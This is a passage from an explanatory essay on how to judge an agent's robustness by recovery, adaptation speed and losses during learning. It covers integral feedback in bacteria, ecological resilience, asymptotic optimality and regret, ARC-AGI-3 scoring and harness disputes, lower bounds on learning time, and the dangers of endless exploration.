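Control engineers call this mechanism integral feedback. The controller adds up its past errors and corrects in proportion to the total. A thermostat that worked this way would keep turning up the heat while the room was too cold, and would stop only at exactly the right temperature. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback.

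A two-line model shows why it works. Let u be the disturbance (the attractant), m the correction (the tags) and A₀ the activity to which the cell returns. Then

A = m − u
dm/dt = k(A₀ − A),

where k is a positive number that sets how strongly the system responds to error. The correction stops changing only when A = A₀. If u jumps and then stays constant, A changes at the same rate as m, so the gap between A and A₀ shrinks in proportion to its size:

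A(t) − A₀ = [A(0) − A₀] × e^(−kt).

Activity therefore returns to A₀ for every positive k, and k affects only how long this takes. The gap between activity and A₀ falls to 37% of its initial size after 1/k seconds, which is 10 seconds when k is 0.1 per second and 100 seconds when k is 0.01. Suppose A₀ is 1 and the disturbance lowers activity to 0.5. Both systems return to 1, but the total shortfall during recovery is 0.5/k, or 5 for the faster system and 50 for the slower one.

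Yi and colleagues argue that some form of integral feedback is necessary for robust perfect adaptation. In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, Xiao and Doyle describe it as well known that the two always occur together in a large class of nonlinear systems.

However, the end result is independent of speed only when the disturbance is constant. If u instead rises steadily by g per second, activity settles at A₀ − g/k and stays there for as long as the rise continues. With g at 0.002 and A₀ at 1, that is 0.98 for the faster system and 0.80 for the slower one. This lasting drop is useful to a bacterium swimming towards food because it keeps the cell going, but in a controller that is supposed to hold A at A₀, it is a lasting error caused by slowness. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers often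 credit the bacterium's robust performance to its guaranteed return to the resting state under constant input, but that a swimming cell keeps changing its own input, and the role of the adaptation rate was still unclear.

Speed also affects the end result if the correction fades. Growth dilutes the molecules in a cell, so a chemical memory fades. Suppose m decays by 0.1% a second in the model above. After the same disturbance of 0.5, the faster system settles 0.005 below its earlier level, and the slower one 0.045 below. Some imperfection of this kind is probably common. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues observed in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial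 chemotaxis* that, even for *E. coli*, researchers had made little effort to measure the precision of adaptation or to find out when that precision fails.

### Two meanings of resilience

Ecologists have disagreed for decades about whether the speed of recovery belongs in the definition of resilience. In 1991, Stuart Pimm defined resilience as "how fast a variable that has been displaced from equilibrium returns to ...", as quoted in *Return times and resilience*. C. S. Holling had used the word since 1973 for the size of the disturbance that an ecosystem can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling named the first meaning engineering resilience and the second ecological resilience. People who judge an agent by whether it recovers in the end care about ecological resilience, the range of states from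 which the agent eventually recovers.

One equation can show both. Let x be the distance from equilibrium, with

dx/dt = −r × x × (1 − x²).

A small displacement shrinks at a rate of about r, so r measures engineering resilience. Any displacement greater than 1 grows, so the rim is at 1 whatever r is. The table gives the time the system takes to return to within 0.01 of equilibrium.

| Starting displacement | Return time, r = 1 | Return time, r = 2 |
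|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.999 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| 1.1 | Never | Never |

Doubling r halves every return time but rescues nothing that starts beyond the rim.

Holling warns that people can damage ecological resilience while improving steadiness and output. On the grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed in intense bursts, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that don't. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses then took over and the land yielded more for a while, but a drought that the grassland would once have survived could now turn it into shrubland almost permanently. Someone who measured only how quickly the grass recovered from small disturbances might have seen no problem.

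Return times can still give a warning. In the equation, the system moves slowly near the rim, so recovery from 0.999 takes nearly twice as long as recovery from 0.5. *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) therefore suggests that lengthening recoveries may be a sign that disturbances are pushing an ecosystem close to the rim of its basin. Lengthening recoveries don't prove this, because a system with a small r is slow everywhere. But an agent that takes longer to recover after each change may deserve some suspicion, even if it has always recovered so far.

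### Recovery in learning theory

Learning theorists have stated the view as a requirement on agents that start out not knowing their environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare an agent's value with the best possible value. Value here means the total of discounted future rewards. Let V(t) be the agent's value from the position it has reached after t steps, and V*(t) the value of the best policy from the same position. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

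V*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞

in every environment in a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rarer and rarer.

A related standard uses the cumulative loss, or regret, L(T). Regret is sublinear if

L(T) / T → 0 as T → ∞,

so that the average loss per episode vanishes. A regret of √T qualifies: it is 10 after 100 episodes and 1,000 after a million, which works out at 0.1 and then 0.001 an episode. None of the three agents in the invented example meets the standard. Their average losses tend towards 30 for A, 5 for B and 15 for C, so even B has only recovered most of the way.

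Asymptotic optimality and regret use different baselines. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) says that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually performs optimally "from its position", however bad that position is. Regret, as defined here, compares the agent with one that played perfectly from the start. An agent stuck in a trap can therefore be asymptotically optimal while its regret grows by the same amount in every episode. *AIXIjs* (2017) adds that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores enough to eventually fall into them.

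Requiring full recovery in every possible environment is also too demanding. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate, for any computable way of discounting future rewards. Their proof uses an agent with two actions. In the first environment, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives nothing, so an agent that becomes optimal must at some point stop making long runs of "down". The second environment is the same except that, after that point, a long enough run of "down" makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it observes the same things as in the first environment and keeps getting ½ forever, when it could have had a value of at least ¾.

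Weak asymptotic optimality is possible in this class for some ways of discounting, but no computer program can achieve it. Asymptotic optimality is easier to achieve in smaller classes. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes agents that are asymptotically optimal in any finite class of environments.

### Guarantees for a limited time

A guarantee about how an agent performs in the limit doesn't constrain how it performs over any finite period. An agent that acts at random for a billion steps and perfectly afterwards meets both standards if it can still undo its early mistakes, even though its owner might well have replaced it before it began to act well.

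In the most general setting, no deadline for finding the reward works in every case, because the "down" run in the second environment could need ten steps or ten billion. *AIXIjs* also makes the point that the time an agent needs depends on its environment. For this reason, Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) doesn't try to give concrete rates of convergence.

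Defenders of the view can reply that for narrower classes of environments, theorists do prove bounds that hold after any given number of steps. A simple one takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent has T rounds in which to choose between two options. Each pays an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and their averages differ by an unknown gap d. The agent tries each option m times and then sticks with the one that has paid more. The trials cost m × d on average, because half of them go to the worse option. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance of then settling on the wrong option is at most e^(−md²/2). The expected loss is therefore

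L(T) ≤ md + T × d × e^(−md²/2).

The first term is at most m, since d can't be more than 1. The second is largest when d = 1/√m, where it comes to about 0.61T/√m. If the agent chooses m = T^(2/3), then

L(T) ≤ 1.61 × T^(2/3)

for any gap and any T of at least 8 (rounding m aside). Over 1,000 rounds the agent loses at most 161 on average, or 0.16 a round. Over a million rounds it loses at most about 16,100, or 0.016 a round. An agent that doesn't know T can start afresh with runs of doubling length and keep a bound of the same form, with a larger constant.

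This answers the objection for environments like this one, but a bound on the loss after T rounds also restricts how slowly the agent can learn, so adaptation time is no longer a separate property from robustness. Flint suggests that one could make a similar change and call something an optimising system if it tends towards its targets "up to time T".

The bound also assumes that the two options' average payoffs never change. If the payoffs swap after the agent has settled on one option, the agent will never detect the swap, because it has stopped testing the other option. Anyone who relies on a recovery guarantee therefore has to compare how long the environment will stay the same with how long the agent needs to recover.

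## The view that fast learning is the measure

Suppose the environment in the invented example changes again every 20 episodes, and each change sets the three agents back to where they started. Agent B needs 50 episodes to reach 95, so it only climbs from 20 to 50 before the next change and loses an average of 65 points an episode. Agent A loses 30. Agent C reaches its ceiling of 85 by episode 10 and loses about 26, the least of the three.

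People who hold the third view judge an agent by its adaptation time, much as some ecologists judge an ecosystem by its return time. Their usual reason is that nobody can prepare an agent for every environment it will meet, so they want to know how little experience it needs to adapt to one it wasn't prepared for.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The best-known argument of this kind is about intelligence, and it carries over to robustness fairly easily. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper from 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can write their own knowledge of chess into a program, or train the program on millions of games. Either way, its strength mostly reflects what they put in. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In outline,

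intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Priors are whatever the learner already has that helps with the task, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training. Experience is the relevant new information the learner gets from the task, so an example that repeats what it already knows adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that practice leaves out. It is zero if the simplest program that handles the practice situations also handles the real ones, and it rises as the real ones require more that practice didn't cover.

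Two people might learn a card game to the same standard in ten hands, even though one of them has played a very similar game for years. Judged only by adaptation time, they are equal. By Chollet's definition, the newcomer learned more efficiently because they started with less prior knowledge.

Chollet measures all three quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, so anyone testing real agents has to replace them with something they can count.

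### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, built such a test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 25 of them public and the rest private. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a key or click on a cell, depending on the game. In some games it can also undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

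The designers tried to keep priors equal across players. They left out words, numbers and familiar symbols and avoided resemblances to existing video games. The remaining priors are basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals.

An action is any turn in which the player submits an input that affects the game. Reasoning, running code and retries inside the model don't count. The foundation acknowledges that it could also have counted data, time, computation or risk. It chose actions to stand for all of these, partly because people and machines can both be scored that way and partly because an action count exposes blind search. The winning agent in a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% by training a network to predict which actions would change the picture, then trying a great many of them. Tim Scarfe, who interviewed the agent's creator, describes the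 method as brute force that collapsed once the organisers began to score action efficiency.

### How the scoring works

Let h be the human baseline for a level, in actions, and a the number of actions the agent took. Then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. (The formula as printed squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 1.32, but the accompanying text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.) Level 1 has a weight of 1 in the game's score, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

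In this invented game, the agent fumbles at first, improves, and then fails on the last level.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 1.15 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8.94 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 59.6%. The maximum score for completing four of the five levels is 66.7%. If the agent had matched the human baseline on level 5, its score would have been 93%. Matching it on level 1 would have added only about 6 points, so a slow start lowers the score only slightly as long as the agent goes on to complete the levels.

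But ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level solved that slowly would earn at most 4%. That seems right for the level itself. But an agent has to complete the levels in order, so one that is stopped while still working out the rules never reaches the later levels, even if it would have played them well. The scores don't distinguish such an agent from one that would never have learned.

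The baseline has changed since the launch on 25 March 2026. At first it was the second-best human player on each level. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that it would be the median player, or the slower of the middle two if the number of players is even. Testing had found a level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. With the second-best player as the baseline, one unlucky choice could dominate a player's score. ARC Prize also raised an agent's maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that a single weak level wouldn't keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a point.

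The median covers only the players who completed the level, so the "human" baseline is harder to match than the average tester's performance. ARC Prize's published figures for the 25 public games total 342 attempts, of which 145 solved the whole game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games. An agent that scores 100% therefore scores well above the average tester.

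### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%, as The Decoder reported.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the picture to the model and the model's move back to the game, and it controls how much of its own history the model can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the lower figure for the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The higher figure is for a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between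 requests and condense long histories instead of cutting them off.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the figures the foundation released on 4 December for this model and two rivals.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
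| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

Much smaller systems have also improved a lot. The foundation runs a competition in which entrants must work offline on limited hardware, and the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor. It learned each game only through its context and its own files, where it recorded the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out.

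### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI had complained in July that the foundation's harness was holding its models back. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two general settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and the other to summarise old history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

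ARC Prize had a good reason to use a bare harness. Researchers can build so much of their own insight into a harness that the score no longer reflects the model. In early tests on a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, so whatever the researchers had built in didn't carry over.

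The Decoder reports that Chollet told OpenAI general-purpose settings are fair if nobody developed them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. The foundation now publishes both scores. It still thinks a truly general AI should manage with the standard harness, which also gives every provider the same conditions.

The provider's harness is probably the better guide to how an agent will cope in a new environment, because it is closer to what people actually use. The gap between the two scores also shows how much adaptation depends on memory. Switching GPT-6 Astra from the standard harness to OpenAI's raised its score by at least 35.9 points at every reasoning setting. With OpenAI's harness, changing the reasoning setting from "none" to "max" raised the score by only 1.9 points, from 96.7% to 98.6%. Adaptation time is therefore a property of the whole agent, including whatever it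 uses to remember, rather than of the model's weights alone.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without any change to its weights. If the first score on a game was below 80, they ran it again at a higher setting and kept the better result, so the figure doesn't only measure how well the model does on its first attempt.

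### Efficient once they grasp the rules

Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff thought an AI might learn to solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person, so they expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. But GPT-6 Astra, with the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

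The foundation now describes a nearly binary pattern in which brute-force methods still waste moves, but a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it has "understood" a game's mechanics. In the recordings, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in an algebraic shorthand, which may help explain this efficiency. The notes covered the positions of objects, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test where it could also run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what it saw.

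These games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. An agent that has learned the rules correctly can therefore plan a whole route before it moves. Nearly all of the difference between a fast learner and a slow one must then come from the period before they learn the rules.

This matters for anyone who reads an averaged performance curve. If an agent grasps one game after 20 actions and another after 200, its performance jumps suddenly in each, but the average over many games rises smoothly. The average adaptation time may not describe any single game well. It also suggests that the rise from below 1% to 100% came mostly from models grasping games that had baffled earlier ones, and less from gradually faster play in games they could already solve. (Whether agents that work through a computer terminal show the same pattern is a question for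 a later section.)

### Actions, dollars and minutes

GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than people do, but it costs much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine attempts, or $12.78 each, plus $5 for each game they solved. If people solved the private games as often as the public ones, each solved game would cost about $35. The private games are harder, so the true figure is probably higher, but people still seem to be several times cheaper. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a tester's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

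Even two settings of one model can rank differently by score and by cost. In the provider's harness, "high" reasoning had the best score, 99.9%, while "max" scored slightly lower but was cheaper. The runs got cheaper with each increase in reasoning, from $23,457 at "none" to $17,332 at "max". If thinking were the main expense, one would expect the cost to rise. Perhaps a model that thinks harder makes fewer moves and so has to read fewer pictures of the game.

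The benchmark's score doesn't reflect clock time or token use, except where the number of moves also changed. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. In the games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times faster with the provider's harness and used about half as many tokens.

Counting actions ignores the time an agent spends thinking. That is fine in these games, because nothing happens until the player moves. It is also roughly fine for an experiment that uses up a rare sample, where an extra hour of thought matters much less than the sample. But a drone that has lost a propeller can't spend an hour thinking. So it is sensible to measure learning speed in whichever resource is scarce where the agent will work.

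The foundation argues that fewer actions also mean less exposure to hazards. That holds on average if actions are about equally dangerous. But human testers could restart a level whenever they liked, and a bad move in a game adds a few more moves at worst. An agent can learn quickly by trying the most informative action first, and outside a game that action is sometimes dangerous, such as releasing the brakes to see what happens.

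### Speed that comes from earlier training

An agent may start fast only because it has met something similar before. Chollet's formula accounts for this by dividing by priors as well as experience. But an action count has no term for priors, so it relies on the games being new to everyone.

The foundation has demonstrated the problem itself by releasing a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a less extreme case, in which Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games by learning from manuals that an agent running on GPT-5.6 had written. This is a clever way to get good play from a cheaper model, but much of the exploration had already happened, and Gemini's action count doesn't include it.

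Training on similar tasks can have the same effect without any manual. ARC Prize describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles like those in ARC Prize's earlier benchmarks, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, the model might hardly need to adapt to a new puzzle. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one of the older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the name of the benchmark.

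ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. GPT-6 Astra's scores come from 55 games that the public has never seen and that were deliberately made different from the public ones, so it is very unlikely to have memorised them. Practice on invented lookalikes is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't normally see what a company has trained on. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on the private games than on the public ones (7.8% against 13.3%), but that doesn't settle whether it had such practice, since people find the private games harder too.

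How much this matters depends on what one wants to predict. A firm that needs an agent for one particular warehouse can measure its adaptation time there and needn't care where the speed came from. If the agent will face environments that nobody has thought of yet, the firm needs to know whether the speed will carry over. A better test would then be to measure how adaptation time grows as the environments become less like anything in the training. Human speed also depends on priors, since the testers brought decades of experience with objects, obstacles and quite possibly video games.

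### The least time an environment allows

Some environments take any agent a long time to learn. Suppose a courier has changed its routes, and either 60% or 40% of its deliveries now arrive on time. An agent has to find out which by watching deliveries, with a 5% chance of being wrong in either case.

Each delivery provides a little evidence. One that arrives on time is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 0.6, and a late one is 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 0.4. Evidence from independent trials multiplies, so it is convenient to take logarithms, which add up instead. If the true rate is 0.6, a delivery adds ln 1.5 to the evidence for 0.6 with probability 0.6 and subtracts the same amount with probability 0.4. The average gain per trial is

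0.6 × ln 1.5 − 0.4 × ln 1.5 = 0.2 × ln 1.5 = 0.081.

The evidence the agent needs follows from the error it may make. Imagine a manager who never sees the deliveries and hears only the agent's verdict. The verdict "0.6" is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if the rate really is 0.6, and the verdict "0.4" is 19 times as likely if it is 0.4. When the rate is 0.6, the verdict therefore carries an average of

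0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19 = 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65.

The agent's verdict depends only on the deliveries it watched, so it can't carry more evidence on average than they did. If the agent watches N deliveries on average, they supply 0.081 × N, even when it decides as it goes along whether to stop. Hence

N ≥ 2.65 / 0.081 = 32.7.

By symmetry, the same minimum applies if the true rate is 0.4. No learning method can average fewer than about 33 trials without making more errors or knowing something in advance.

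An agent can get very close to this floor by simply stopping as soon as one outcome is ahead by a fixed number. Requiring a lead of seven takes 31 trials on average and gives the wrong answer 5.5% of the time, while requiring a lead of eight takes an average of 37 trials and lowers the error rate to 3.8%.

If the possible rates are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, each trial supplies 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76, and the floor is 2.65 / 1.76 = 1.5 trials. In practice the agent needs about 2, because it can only observe whole deliveries and one delivery leaves a 10% chance of error.

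| Success rates to tell apart | Average evidence per trial | Fewest trials on average, with 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.55 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.081 | 33 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.020 | 132 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0008 | 3,312 |

When the gap between the rates is small, halving it roughly quadruples the trials needed.

An agent that takes 40 trials to tell 0.6 from 0.4 is doing very well, at about 1.2 times the minimum its environment allows. One that takes 10 trials to tell 0.9 from 0.1 is slow, at more than six times the minimum. Ranking them by raw adaptation time would reverse that order. Anyone comparing learning speeds across environments should first divide each adaptation time by the minimum for its environment.

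Judging agents by raw speed would also reward guessing. An agent that watches 11 deliveries and goes with the majority finishes in a third of the time, but it is wrong in 25% of cases. If an agent regularly finishes faster than the floor without making extra errors, it must have had another source of information. It may have already known the courier, so that its speed comes from priors, or it may have found a more informative test than watching deliveries, such as asking for the new timetable. If an agent can choose among tests, the floor has to be based on the most informative one.

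ARC-AGI-3 makes a rough correction of this kind by dividing the human baseline by the agent's actions, since a game whose rules take longer to discover raises both numbers. GPT-6 Astra needed less than half as many actions as the baseline on average, and because the score is capped, an agent that learned twice as fast as Astra would score no higher. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions a player would need if it already knew the rules, and treats the difference between that number and the best human first attempt as the number of actions exploration takes. The same difference calculated for an agent would be a better measure of its learning than its score is, at least in games where one observation can settle a rule. In an environment as noisy as the courier's, even a perfect learner would need dozens of observations.

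## The view that losses and survival during adaptation decide

A controller learning how a greenhouse's new boiler behaves in January can do a lot of harm while it is still unsure, unlike an agent that watches a courier's deliveries. Suppose one controller learns the boiler in three nights, but on the second night it lets the temperature fall to −4°C and the tomatoes die. Another takes three weeks and wastes some gas every night, but never lets the greenhouse get colder than 8°C. No grower would want the first controller, even though it adapted much faster.

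On the fourth view, speed is valuable only when it reduces losses. An agent usually loses something in every episode where it is still wrong, so a faster learner usually loses less. If a faster learner loses more, as in the greenhouse, people who hold this view prefer the slower one. They care about speed most where a loss is permanent, because an agent that finds the right answer too late gets nothing from it.

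A fast way of learning can also be dangerous. For example, an agent that learns from 20 experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, has an 18% chance of being destroyed before it finishes. An agent that learns from 60 gentler experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of destroying it, takes three times as long but has a 6% chance of being destroyed.

### The length of the period and the discount factor

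Learning theorists usually write regret as an expected value, since chance can affect both the agent and its environment. If P* is the best possible average score per episode, then

L(T) = T × P* − E[P(1) + P(2) + … + P(T)],

where E means the average over all the ways chance could turn out. This is the sum of shortfalls from the performance curve, averaged over luck. If an agent takes n episodes to adapt, loses a per episode on average while it does so, and then settles d below the best score, the sum comes to

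L(T) = n × a + (T − n) × d.

Adaptation time n therefore matters only in combination with a, the average loss while learning. Over a long period, the second term is the larger one. This is why, in the invented example, Agent A had the smallest loss over the shortest periods and Agent B had the smallest over the longest.

Someone who cares more about early rewards than late ones can multiply the shortfall in episode t by γ^(t−1), where γ is the discount factor. This has much the same effect as shortening the period. By this measure, A is best if γ is below about 0.916, C if γ is between about 0.916 and 0.993, and B if γ is higher.

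*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, uses an effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards together carry less than some small share of the total weight. For a share of 1%, the horizon is 44 steps when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 459 steps when γ is 0.99. So if an agent with γ = 0.9 and steady rewards is certain to be destroyed after step 44, its discounted total falls by less than 1%. An owner who wants to keep the agent for years shouldn't judge it by that total.

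### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that environments are ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible states, from which an agent can never return to good performance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that in an ergodic environment every mistake is recoverable and there is no real danger.

Without that assumption, no learner can guarantee success. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a round from a machine with a lever that nobody has pulled. In one possible world, pulling the lever permanently raises the reward to 1 a round. In another, it destroys the agent, which then earns nothing. The two worlds look identical until the agent pulls the lever, so the probability p that it ever does so must be the same in both.

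In the first world, an agent that never pulls the lever loses 0.5 a round compared with the best policy, so its expected long-run loss is 0.5 × (1 − p) a round. In the second world, an agent that pulls it loses 0.5 a round, so the expected loss is 0.5 × p. The two expected losses add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. However fast the agent learns, its average loss can't approach zero in both worlds. To avoid this, it needs evidence it can get without pulling the lever, such as a warning label or the wreck of an agent that pulled it.

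### Why an agent that never stops exploring comes to grief

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that it is also dangerous to aim only for asymptotic optimality, a more modest goal that even an agent stuck in a trap can achieve.

Their main theorem concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer program could simulate, including environments with an element of chance. (Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent can achieve this applies only to agents that never act at random. An agent called Inq, which explores at random, does achieve it for the usual kind of discounting.)

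The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent gives up some behaviour for good after 100 tries, such as pressing a red button five times in a row. There is a possible environment that matches the real one up to that point, but in which the 101st try brings a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that try, so it never finds out which environment it is in. If it is in the second, it misses those rewards and isn't asymptotically optimal. It must therefore try the behaviour again, and the same argument applies after every later try. As long as the opportunity keeps recurring, the agent must take it infinitely often.

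This step needs the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the real environment brings the agent's value close to 1. An agent already receiving endless near-perfect rewards would have no reason to try anything else. The assumption is fairly mild, since it allows a reward of 1 to occur infinitely often, provided that rewards aren't near-perfect over most of the agent's effective horizon. Inq and the other known agents of this type keep trying everything even when the assumption is false.

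For the second step, suppose the agent keeps getting the opportunity to do something with at least a 1% chance of destroying it. Because it tries everything, it takes that opportunity again and again. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99^n, which is 37% after 100 attempts, 0.7% after 500, and zero in the limit. It can avoid destruction only if the opportunities stop coming. The same reasoning works for any event, so the general theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually has no recurring, recognisable chance of bringing it about. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents the result is slightly weaker, since opportunities may keep arising, but not with any steady frequency.

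Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world with no way to destroy itself must have lost a great deal of its power to act. They note that staff in psychiatric hospitals know that even a pen gives a patient that capacity. Their claim is a judgement about advanced agents and not part of the proof. Incapacitation would be harmless for a chess program, and a warehouse robot behind a good fence might still do its job without being able to reach anything that could destroy it.

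The theorem also doesn't specify how long an agent will last, and one that explores rarely enough may last longer than anyone needs it to. An agent that gives up the guarantee can explore less, or stop exploring. AIXI, an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by its probability and maximises expected reward, may stop exploring for good. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is a 25% chance that the second action gives 1 from the start and a 50% chance that it never will, and it has a discount factor of 0.9.

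Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for playing safe. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will lose half of the possible reward forever and never know. That loss seems acceptable. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

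There are also intermediate policies, such as taking only actions that the agent can probably reverse, or letting a mentor explore for it (discussed in a later section).

### Survival as a deadline

Biologists have studied the same problem in populations that must evolve or die out. A population has no goal, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here, but the arithmetic of its survival applies to agents too. When the environment suddenly becomes so harsh that individuals no longer replace themselves, the population starts to shrink, and it can survive only if natural selection spreads better-adapted variants in time. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) credits Gomulkiewicz and Holt with naming this process evolutionary rescue.

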